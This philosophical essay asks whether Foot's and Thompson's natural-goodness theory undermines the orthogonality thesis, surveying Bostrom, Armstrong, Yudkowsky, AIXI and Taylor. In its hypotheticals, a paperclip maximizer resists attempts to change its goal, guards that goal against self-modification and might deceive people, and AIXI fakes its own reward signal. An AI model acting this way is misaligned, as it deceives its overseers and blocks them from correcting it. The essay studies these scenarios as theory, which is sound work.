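# Do naturalist theories of goodness undermine the idea that intelligence and goals are independent?

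## The question and the ideas behind it

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial agent, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an example of a machine with an arbitrary goal. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the machine's goal system. The machine then turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resists every attempt to change its goal.

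A common reaction is that a machine this intelligent would see that its goal is pointless. Bostrom's own account of superintelligence makes this reaction understandable. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, including "general wisdom", and adds that it would also answer ethical questions better than people do, so far as thinking can settle them. The paperclip maximizer could therefore be better at moral philosophy than any human and still have no goal except making paperclips. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that such a machine would master human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, yet never apply it to its own directive. He accepts that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

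Aaronson's doubt rests mostly on history and on what education has done for human beings. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition could support it with a theory. On their view, what is good in a creature depends on what kind of creature it is, and a creature that reasons well aims at that good. If the same holds for every agent able to reason, perhaps a very capable machine cannot have just any goal. Few writers have used this tradition to directly challenge the usual view of machine goals, so anyone who wants to make the argument has to draw on work that philosophers did for other purposes.

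The idea that intelligence and goals are independent is called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) named it in *The Superintelligent Will* and gave it its usual wording, which is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". This means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom's examples include an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that wants only to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

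He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he explains as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This sense does not cover judgement about which ends are worth pursuing.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which most people do to stay out of trouble so that they can get on with the things they care about. The paperclip maximizer would have many instrumental goals, such as acquiring steel, energy, money and a knowledge of metallurgy, and it would drop any of them that stopped helping it make paperclips. Survival can be either kind of goal. People usually value staying alive partly for its own sake. An artificial agent might give its survival no final value and still protect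 itself, because it could not pursue its final goals if someone switched it off. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Intelligence plainly shapes instrumental goals, since intelligence in Bostrom's sense is the ability to find means to an end.

### Naturalism about goodness

Whether the maximizer's goal is really pointless, or merely unattractive to human beings, is partly a question for metaethics, the study of what goodness is rather than which acts and lives are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* covers questions such as whether there are moral facts, how they relate to facts about psychology or happiness, how anyone learns about them, and how a moral standard could give a person a reason to act.

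The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes moral naturalism as the view that moral facts are natural facts, usually understood as facts that scientific methods can uncover, and that they hold regardless of what anyone believes or feels. The textbook example is the theory that goodness is pleasure, which implies that finding out whether something is good is the same as finding out whether it is pleasant. Non-naturalists agree that there are moral facts but think they are a separate kind of fact, and supernaturalists usually trace them to God. Anti-realists deny that any moral facts hold independently of people's attitudes. These categories simplify the views, and naturalists themselves agree on little about what makes a fact "natural".

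The best-known objection to naturalism comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1903, he considered any natural property that someone might offer as the meaning of "good", such as pleasantness. A person who understands both words can sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, but not whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Moore concluded that goodness must be a separate, non-natural property. Many naturalists reply that two different concepts can refer to the same thing. For example, water is H2O, but people had the concept of water long before they had the concept of H2O.

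The naturalist theories that matter for machine goals start from living things, and they rest partly on a point about the logic of the word "good" that the British philosopher Peter Geach made in *Good and Evil* (1956). The statement that something is a red car breaks into the statements that it is red and that it is a car. Geach imagines that he sees the colour of a distant car, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. Two people could not learn that something is a good car by combining one's report that it is good with the other's that it is a car. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal.

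What an attributive adjective conveys depends on the noun it modifies. A good knife cuts cleanly and keeps its edge, while a good wolf has a keen nose and hunts well with its pack. Geach argues that this does not make "good" ambiguous, and he compares it to "the square of" in arithmetic. There is no single number by which every number can be multiplied to give its square, but "the square of" still has one meaning, and each number has one definite square. Similarly, he thinks, once it is clear what a knife is, what makes a good one does not depend on people's tastes. Someone who does not know what a hygrometer is for does not properly know what the word means, and so cannot know what a good one would be.

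Geach concludes that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind. The opponents he calls Objectivists accept what he says about knives and cars, but hold that "good" has a different sense in "pleasure is good", one that doesn't depend on an implied noun. Geach also admits that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than from "knife" to "good knife". He believes that philosophers can take it, but in this paper he does not say what a good human action is.

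Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who died in 2010, and her student Michael Thompson gave an account of that step. They held that for a living thing, the relevant noun is the name of its life form, Thompson's term for the kind to which an organism belongs, understood through how members of that kind live. Foot called goodness of this sort "natural goodness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she held that virtue makes a person good as a human being in the same way that firm, unblighted green flesh makes a cactus good as a cactus.

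Geach's point is a problem for anyone who wants to call the paperclip maximizer bad, because they must say what it is a bad example of. It is very good as a paperclip maximizer and very bad as office equipment, but the second standard comes from its owners, and the machine need not adopt it. A naturalist who wants to criticise the machine's final goal needs a noun that applies to the machine and carries a standard other than its existing goal.

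### Possible goals, good goals and likely goals

People arguing about machine goals often conflate three questions: which goals an agent could have, which goals would be good or rational for it to have, and which goals the systems people build are likely to have.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, presents it in *Orthogonality Thesis* as a claim about the whole space of possible agent designs, which includes an agent that makes paperclips and one that is kind. The thesis does not imply that either is better, or that all moralities are equally sound. Bostrom likewise sets aside whether a machine's behaviour would count as justified or prudent, because a system whose behaviour was neither could still have enormous influence on the world.

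How likely a combination of goal and intelligence is to exist is a separate question from whether it is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that a combination may be logically possible without being easy to build, and he applies this to goals that respect human beings as well as to arbitrary ones. He also remarks in the paper that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence, which the orthogonality thesis does not provide.

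Readers easily lose track of this distinction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes two small polls on what people take the thesis to imply. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and some people may have understood "no relationship" to mean only that neither thing strictly implies the other. But the name adds to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis more carefully, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare or the objective moral good.

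Aaronson grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist, and rejects only what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis. He believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He suspects that when a mind combines great intelligence with a very strange goal, someone has usually gone to some trouble to separate its goals from its intelligence.

A theory of goodness is most directly about which goals are good. By itself it does not bear on the orthogonality thesis, because showing that a goal is bad does not show that nobody can have it. Cruelty is bad, for example, but plenty of intelligent people have been cruel. To contradict Bostrom, a naturalist therefore needs further premises linking which goals are good to which goals an intelligent agent can have.

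### The argument in steps

Foot and Thompson developed their theory for plants, animals and human beings. The following argument is a reconstruction of how someone might extend it to machines.

1. A living thing's life form fixes what counts as goodness in it.
2. An artificial agent has a life form, or something that does the same work.
3. Reasoning well about what to do includes having ends that are good by that standard.
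4. High capability requires reasoning well in that sense.

Therefore a highly capable agent cannot hold just any final goal.

Step 1 is the core of Foot's and Thompson's theory. Step 2 extends it to things that are not alive, at least in the ordinary sense. Without Step 2, the standard might be sound for wolves and people but not apply to software.

Step 3 generalises Foot's late view of practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that what counts as good practical reasoning depends on the reasoner's species. On this view, people who ignore what human beings need are reasoning badly, however efficiently they get what they want.

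The argument conflicts with Bostrom's view at step 4. He allows that an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. If he is right, and steps 1 to 3 are true, the paperclip maximizer is a poor reasoner and a defective member of its kind, but it still turns the Earth into paperclips.

The argument conflicts with Bostrom's thesis only if being a capable agent requires having good ends. If capable agents merely tend to have good ends, the conclusion is only about which goals are likely, and Bostrom could accept it without changing his thesis. A strict requirement would exclude some final goals, perhaps including making paperclips, but ends that are good by the standard of an artificial life form need not be good for people.

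Two other arguments for a limit on goals do not depend on these steps. The first is the doctrine of the guise of the good, which Geach quotes in its medieval Latin form. According to this doctrine, an agent can want or intend something only if it sees that thing as good in some respect, so it could not have a goal that looked entirely worthless to it. The second is biocentric metaethics, the family of views on which value, or having goals at all, depends on being a living thing with its existence at stake. On these views, a machine that is not alive has no final goals of its own. Francis Heylighen (2026) argues along these lines in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* about the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

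## What the orthogonality thesis claims and what supports it

Humans have met very few of the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but Bostrom suggests that they would be close together in the space of possible minds because their brains had nearly the same structure. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

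This is a good reason to stop assuming that machines will want what people want, but a weaker reason to think that high intelligence can go with any goal, because a very large space of possible minds may still lack some combinations of intelligence and goals. Bostrom's more direct reason is that an agent can use skill at predicting events and finding good plans to pursue any goal. Since that skill is all he means by intelligence, much of the thesis follows from the definition. The definition does not settle whether a mind with only a trivial goal could develop that skill to a high level.

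### The exceptions

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to the processes that decide what the agent does, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, a description of world peace in a file that no program opens is not a goal of the computer. Bostrom's last exception is for minds that can change themselves, since an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

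Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

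These exceptions are all about computation or self-reference. None of them excludes making paperclips, or any other goal, because it is bad or pointless. A naturalist who wants to limit the goals of intelligent agents needs a different kind of exception.

### If beliefs can motivate

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that action also takes a desire. A person who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about goodness and go on making paperclips. If he was wrong, and nobody can really believe that suffering is bad without wanting to prevent it, then a machine intelligent enough to learn that suffering is bad would gain a new goal.

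Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

One possibility is that the agent has standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. A machine might have some motivation to prevent suffering because it believes suffering is bad, but a stronger desire to make paperclips. This works if a moral belief just adds one motive to the others, but not if really holding the belief removes the desires that conflict with it.

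High intelligence might also not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be a superb engineer and never form any view about what is good. This is easy to accept for intelligence in Bostrom's 2012 sense, but harder for the superintelligence he described in 2003, which would answer ethical questions better than people do. That machine would presumably have the beliefs, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis would need to explain why they didn't motivate it.

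The remaining possibility is a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. If someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal, a theory about how beliefs and desires interact would not apply to it. But the less a system resembles something with beliefs and desires, the easier it is to deny that it has final goals.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers use "rational" to mean more than being good at finding ways to achieve one's goals. His example is a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", whom the philosopher Derek Parfit invented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, but doesn't care at all about any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday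 comes, the agony matters to him as much as it would to anyone. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and his indifference is just a fact about him.

Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could skilfully compare surgeons, calculate the risks and book a painful operation for a Tuesday. So a person's ends can be wrong, or at least very odd, without any mistake about means. The example gives weaker support to the claim that an agent could have no ordinary ends at all. Parfit's man has normal concerns apart from one strange gap, which makes him very different from a mind that cares only about paperclips.

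Bostrom's boldest claim is that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and even if anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. An agent might be flawless at finding means to its goals and still lack whatever else full understanding requires. Bostrom doesn't argue that an agent could have this skill without full understanding at every level of ability, and step 4 of the naturalist's argument denies that it could.

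Yudkowsky says the orthogonality thesis directly contradicts "universalist moral internalism", his name for the view that knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that understands it. Bostrom avoids the conflict by allowing that the paperclip maximizer might not fully understand morality. Yudkowsky compares this move to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a general claim by redefining its terms. The machine he describes can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong. If it still lacks "true" understanding, that makes no difference to what it can do.

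### A planner with an empty slot

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives a compact version of the case for the thesis. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. A utility function, U, gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of a policy, E[U | π], is the average of U over everything that might happen under that policy, weighted by probability. An ideal planner picks

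argmax over π of E[U | π]

which means the policy with the highest expected utility. The formula puts no condition on what U measures.

Suppose a planner has three plans. Plan A makes 10 paperclips for certain. Plan B makes 30 paperclips with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes none. Plan C makes 1 paperclip and grows 8 saplings. The table gives the expected utility of each plan under four utility functions.

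| What U measures | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 10 | 15 | 1 | B |
| Number of saplings | 0 | 0 | 8 | C |
| 1 for at least ten paperclips, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Paperclips plus twice the number of saplings | 10 | 15 | 17 | C |

The planner uses the same forecasts and compares the plans in the same way in every row. Only U changes, and each of the three plans is best under some choice of U.

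Now suppose the planner becomes better at forecasting and finds that Plan B has only a 0.2 chance of success, which lowers that plan's expected yield to 6 paperclips. A planner that counts paperclips switches to Plan A, and one that counts saplings stays with Plan C. Better knowledge can change which plan the planner chooses, but nothing in the calculation changes what it counts.

Armstrong says that the thesis is trivially true for an agent whose program acts on a utility function written into it by a programmer, because the programmer could replace that function with any other. But he also points out that many kinds of agent, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate utility function.

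### AIXI

The planner in the example already knows what its plans will do. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent, AIXI, that has to learn what its actions will do. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but there are computable approximations, such as AIXItl.

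Armstrong argues that AIXI can pursue any goal that someone can measure, because that person can set up a signal that rewards AIXI when the world meets the goal. But AIXI's range of goals is narrower than this suggests, because it maximises the reward it receives. If it could fake the signal, it would get as much reward as it would from making real paperclips. Yudkowsky, who defends the thesis, similarly says that AIXItl can have goals only about functions of its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to redesign it to pursue creating huge diamonds in the outside world. He can accept this because the thesis requires only that for each goal, some possible design can pursue it, not that every design can pursue every goal.

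In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow the agent a wider range of goals. They replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and percepts, and they prove that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, requiring continuity excludes goals that depend only on what happens in the infinitely long run, where no finite stretch of history affects how well the goal is met.

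Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a finite history and then nothing more, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies. On this interpretation, an agent that dies under the original formula collects no further reward, but whoever writes a more general utility function has to decide what a history that ends is worth, so even the value of staying alive is a free choice. The more general functions don't solve the diamond problem, because they still depend only on what the agent does and perceives, so a perfect illusion of diamonds would score as highly as real ones.

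### Armstrong's argument in three steps

The first step of Armstrong's argument connects AIXI, which is impossible to build, to real machines. He imagines a being with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal G, which tries to design a machine that could exist and would pursue G as effectively as possible. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal, even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years and every motive to succeed.

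This thought experiment proves less than it may seem to. If no efficient real-world agent could have goal G, the super-designer would fail, and Armstrong acknowledges that all the failures he lists follow from that one claim. The thought experiment shows how strong the claim is, but readers still have to judge whether it is too strong to believe.

The second step is about machines with roughly human abilities. Human beings have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and Armstrong thinks that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal a person has ever had. For stranger goals, he starts from the fact that a person with a gun to their head will work at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. He proposes a machine with two parts. One is a capable reasoner that wants above all to avoid punishment. The other is a simple component that checks progress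 towards G and punishes the reasoner when there is none. The whole machine then pursues G. A critic could answer that the reasoner's final goal is still to avoid punishment, and that G is only a means to it. Armstrong expects that a humanlike reasoner would soon adopt G as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

The third step is about superintelligence, where Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable. He considers two ways it could fail. "Convergence" would mean that every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a few goals. "Incompleteness" would mean only that there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. Against convergence, he argues that an agent with goal G that improves itself or builds a successor has a strong reason to preserve G, because changing it would make G less likely to be achieved. Convergence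 would require nearly all such agents to fail to preserve their goals, even those that knew about the danger and tried their hardest to avoid it.

Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, and that incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis. A naturalist therefore doesn't have to show that every superintelligence would share one morality, only that there are some goals a mind that reasons well could not have.

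Armstrong's argument from oracles bears more directly on that possibility. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. Someone could connect an oracle to an ordinary human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G. A critic who rejects this argument has to say either that nobody could build an oracle or that it would refuse to answer questions asked in pursuit of some goals. Both replies are possible, but each requires a claim about prediction that does not obviously follow from a theory of goodness.

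### Being paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky begins with ordinary people instead of ideal agents. He supposes that aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty in working out how to make a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips each policy would lead to and look for the policies that led to the most. They would also keep growing food, because workers need to eat. These are factual questions, and the answers do not depend on why anyone is asking. So, he argues, there could be an agent that works through the same questions without any payment, because it wants paperclips.

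He distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version is that, because people could work out how to make paperclips, there could be an agent that makes them for their own sake. The strong version adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that the only difficulty in its thinking is the difficulty of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible whatever the payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

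Yudkowsky describes two possible discoveries, either of which would count against the strong version of the thesis. One is that an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are. An agent that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot and could therefore become more intelligent. The other is that an agent that rewrites its own program would find it unusually hard to keep an aim such as making paperclips. An Aristotelian who thinks that bad ends are a failure of reason has good cause to look for something like the blind spot.

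Yudkowsky doesn't expect such trouble, and he explains why with a story about Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he could foresee the deaths. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become kind because it could foresee that there would be fewer paperclips. This gives the machine a motive to keep its goal, but it doesn't establish whether the machine could do so through many rounds of redesign.

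Yudkowsky also considers the objection that his case proves too much. If the space of possible minds is so large that one of them must want only paperclips, then one of them must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody would expect that mind to be a great engineer. He accepts this as a fair reply to the argument from the number of possible minds, but sees no similar reply to the argument from payment. A paperclip maximizer can do science as well as anyone because it can see that science leads to paperclips, whereas a mind with bad arithmetic would keep making wrong predictions. If wanting only paperclips is an error, it need not make the agent's beliefs about the world less accurate.

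The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even for a version that allowed the machine to be only half as efficient as its best rivals. He was willing to call that version "very likely". He also thought that if very efficient agents turned out to be unable to have some goal, that goal was much more likely to be human values than paperclips. A failure of the thesis could therefore be bad for people.

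Defenders now usually give a shorter version of the argument from payment. *Orthogonality* (2025), a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses tiny titanium cubes in place of paperclips. It argues that a person who had to sell cubes to feed their family would not stop making them after realising that cubes are boring. For any mind that can work out how to make cubes for pay, there could be another with the same calculations "hooked right into the action system", so that it makes cubes without being paid. Such a machine could do very well in a written exam on ethics and never act on its answers, just as an alien might learn to predict exactly which jokes people will laugh at without finding any of them funny.

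A cube seller who works to feed a family has many other ends, and these affect when they rest, what risks they take and when they give up. The example shows that a person with a full human life can apply their intelligence to a dull task. Concluding that their intelligence would work just as well without those other ends requires a further assumption.

### From possible to likely

Müller and Cannon, who also object that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, present the orthogonality thesis as an extra premise in that case. The argument needs such a premise because a superintelligence that was bound to be ethical would not be a threat. The premise only has to establish that it is possible for a superintelligence not to be ethical. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is suitably modest in concluding that, if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power,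 people should not be extremely confident in advance that a new system won't seek power, however intelligent it is.

Critics complain that defenders often go further and treat strange goals as the normal result. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) separates "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality. It accepts the logical claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is a possible design, but rejects the empirical claim that goals like this would probably survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. On this account, the paperclip maximizer is a fair illustration of the logical claim, but people who use it often assume the empirical claim without arguing for it. A commenter on *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* argues that the thesis is useless except as history because it is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to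 1.

The point about probability is correct, but "useless" is too strong. Some people argue that a superintelligence would be safe because it would be too intelligent to want anything terrible, and the possibility of a counterexample is enough to answer them. It isn't enough to answer someone who thinks developers will probably manage to give their systems decent goals. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about training.

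Defenders differ in how carefully they distinguish what is possible from what is likely. *If Anyone Builds It* states that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and argues separately that the easier ones are dangerous. Armstrong defends the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of machines that people could build. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that knowing how intelligent a machine is tells us almost nothing about its goals. His arguments support the first reading but leave the second open.

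### Whether ends form a separate part

The formal argument assumes that an agent's ends can be written as a function, separate from its beliefs and methods of reasoning. Foot and Thompson did not write about utility functions, but a naturalist could use their view to dispute this assumption. If working out what to do includes working out which ends are worth having, then a planner that is given its ends does only part of practical reasoning. The formula would then describe one special kind of agent rather than practical reason in general.

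This reply to the orthogonality thesis is incomplete. The thesis requires only one possible agent for each goal, and an agent of the special kind would meet that requirement. The naturalist also has to argue that such an agent could not be highly capable in the real world. That possibility remains open, because the agents for which the thesis is plainly true, such as AIXI, need more computing power than anyone could ever have.

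Heylighen considers an absolute separation of intelligence from values unrealistic. In his view, evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but it does not show that a mind designed differently must combine the two.

Jessica Taylor gives a more general argument in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Maximising expected utility in a complex environment takes far too much computation, so every real agent has to use shortcuts. Taylor expects both the beliefs and the values of such agents to become more consistent as they grow more intelligent, which would mean that their values change along with their beliefs. An agent also has to express its goals in the concepts it has. If a paperclip maximiser came to understand the world through an unfamiliar physics, it would have to decide what counted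 as a paperclip in the new terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this.

Taylor also shows that the line between beliefs and values can be arbitrary. In the earlier example, the planner gives Plan B a 0.5 chance of success and counts every paperclip as 1. Suppose a second planner puts the chance at two in three, but counts each paperclip as half as valuable in the circumstances where Plan B would succeed. Its expected utilities for Plans A, B and C are about 6.7, 10 and 0.67. These are two-thirds of the first planner's 10, 15 and 1, so the two planners always rank the plans in the same order. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell which planner was more optimistic about Plan B and which valued paperclips more.

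This is a problem for claims about the "final goal" of a brain or a neural network, where an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, but not for a planner whose programmer can find U in the code. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that test both planners have the same goal.

Taylor's arguments mostly challenge the strong version of the thesis, though Taylor has some doubts about the weak one too. They give the naturalist only limited help, because Taylor grants that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and does not claim that values must improve when they change as a mind becomes more intelligent.

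## How natural goodness derives a standard from a life form

Step 1 of the naturalist's argument is that a living thing's life form determines what counts as good in it. Everyday judgements about animals follow this pattern. A vet examining a limping cat can tell that something is wrong with its leg without asking what the cat is worth to anyone. Thompson's essay *The Representation of Life* (1995) and Foot's book *Natural Goodness* (2001) explain how such judgements work, and Foot argues that moral judgements about people work the same way.

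### Statements about a kind

The derivation begins with sentences such as "bobcats breed in the spring", which are common in field guides and nature documentaries. Thompson calls them Aristotelian categoricals. Their standard form is "The S is F" or "S's do F", where S is a kind of living thing and F is something its members have or do. A documentary may show a mother with three cubs while the narrator says that the female bobcat bears two to four. If those cubs died, the crew could film another family later in the summer without misleading anyone, because the narration describes bobcats in general. The present tense is also unusual, since a person can truly say in December that bobcats breed in the spring.

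Unlike rough statistics, these sentences can be true even when most individuals do not fit them. Human beings have 32 teeth, although most people do not have exactly 32. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, give a more striking example from two biologists' account of the monarch butterfly. The biologists write that all monarchs go through five larval stages, and then that studies have found death rates of over 90% among eggs and larvae. The first statement is true as a description of how a monarch develops, though it would be false as a statistic.

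Thompson also points out that statements about a kind combine in a way that statistics do not. If S's are F and S's are G, then S's are both F and G. But if 60% of the cats in a town are black and 60% are male, as few as 20% may be black males. Joining enough true statements about a kind can even produce a description that fits no individual that has ever lived.

Thompson argues that "bobcats breed in the spring" can't be explained as "each bobcat breeds in the spring unless something interferes", because nobody can tell what counts as interference without already knowing how bobcats live. For example, newborn cubs die if their mother leaves them and grow if she feeds them. Someone who knew nothing about bobcats might take the feeding to be the interference. To see that it isn't, they would need to know that bobcats nurse their young, which is another Aristotelian categorical.

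Thompson thinks people rely on such statements even when they describe a single animal. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth in a human being, and examining the dividing cell more closely will not show which it is. Thompson imagines a kind of shark that lives on plankton, which it filters from the water through its sides. It sometimes chases and swallows small fish, but their flesh never enters its blood, and it later spews out what it swallowed to frighten predators. The shark is not eating the fish, although it seems to be. To recognise eating, breathing or reproduction, an observer needs some idea of how creatures of that kind live. Since being alive consists in doing things like these, Thompson concludes that recognising anything as alive already involves the idea of a life form.

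### From the kind to the individual

Thompson infers a natural defect in an individual from two premises. If "the S is F" and "this S is not F" are both true, then this S is defective in not being F. A worker bee without a sting is defective because worker bees have stings, but, as Millum (2006) points out in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, a wolf without a sting is not.

Foot thought that the rule as it stands would find too many defects. Hearts pump blood and also make a sound, but a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it. She therefore added a requirement that the trait play a part in the life of the kind. Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, quotes her summary of the resulting derivation, which has four stages. For the speed of a deer, they are:

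1. Deer, like other animals and plants, keep themselves alive and reproduce.
2. Deer escape from predators by running, whereas some other prey animals hide, burrow or climb.
3. A deer should therefore be able to run at a certain speed.
4. This deer cannot, so it is defective in that respect.

The derivation does not depend on what people want from deer. A hunter might prefer slow deer, but Foot calls the goodness of a slow deer to a hunter secondary, because it depends on the interests of another species. Deep roots are naturally good in an oak because they hold it upright and draw in nutrients. Its spreading branches may also be good for giving people shade, but only in the secondary sense.

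The norm comes from how deer live in their natural habitat, not from how life turns out for one deer. A slow deer therefore has a defect even if it does very well in a zoo, and speed is still good in a deer even if the fastest one is the first to run into a hunter's trap. The norm would also stay the same if defects became common. Lockhart and Lott say that if injury or disease left most nine-banded armadillos with three legs, it would still be true that the nine-banded armadillo has four. Species do evolve, so Foot's statements describe a kind during a particular period, but one year of widespread injury or disease would not change the kind's way of life.

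Some true statements about a kind do not imply a norm. Foot's example is that the blue tit has a blue patch on its head, which she assumes plays no part in feeding, defence, growth or reproduction. On that assumption, a blue tit without the patch is, as Land (2019) puts it, merely unusual. A peacock with a dull tail, however, is defective, because peacocks attract mates with their tails. The difference depends on facts about the birds, so if ornithologists found that blue tits chose their mates by the patch, Foot would have to say that a bird without one had a defect.

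Foot's example of the free-riding wolf brings the theory closer to ethics. Wolves hunt in packs, but this one eats its share of the kill without joining the hunt. Foot judges it defective because hunting together is how wolves get their food, even though this wolf is well fed and avoids the danger. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, mentions it alongside a honeybee that does not dance, and notes that neither animal need suffer from what it lacks. A trait can therefore be good in an individual that gains nothing from having it.

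### Promises and the human life form

Foot originally planned to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness*. Lott (2018) explains in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that by "grammar" Foot meant the logical connections among a class of judgements. Foot claims that these connections stay the same whether the judgement is about a deer's legs or a person's will (what the person chooses and intends).

The content changes a great deal for human beings, beginning with the first stage. For plants and other animals, the relevant life consists roughly of self-maintenance and reproduction. Foot denies that human good is limited to these. She says that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that choosing to have no children need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a straightforward misreading to suppose that she recommends virtue as a means to survival and reproduction.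 She also says that reason brings a "sea change". Other animals go for the good things they see, while "human beings go for what they see as good", so we can evaluate their reasons as well.

Foot's main example of a human need is the need to make promises. People depend on one another, and promises give them a way to ensure that others will do things for them. The derivation then works much as it did for the wolf. Human beings live by cooperating, and they do this partly by making and keeping promises. A human being should therefore keep promises, and a person who breaks them whenever it is advantageous is defective. This defect is moral, unlike poor eyesight, because it lies in the person's will. An individual may gain from breaking a promise, but Foot thinks this doesn't refute the norm, just as the deer in the trap doesn't refute the value of speed.

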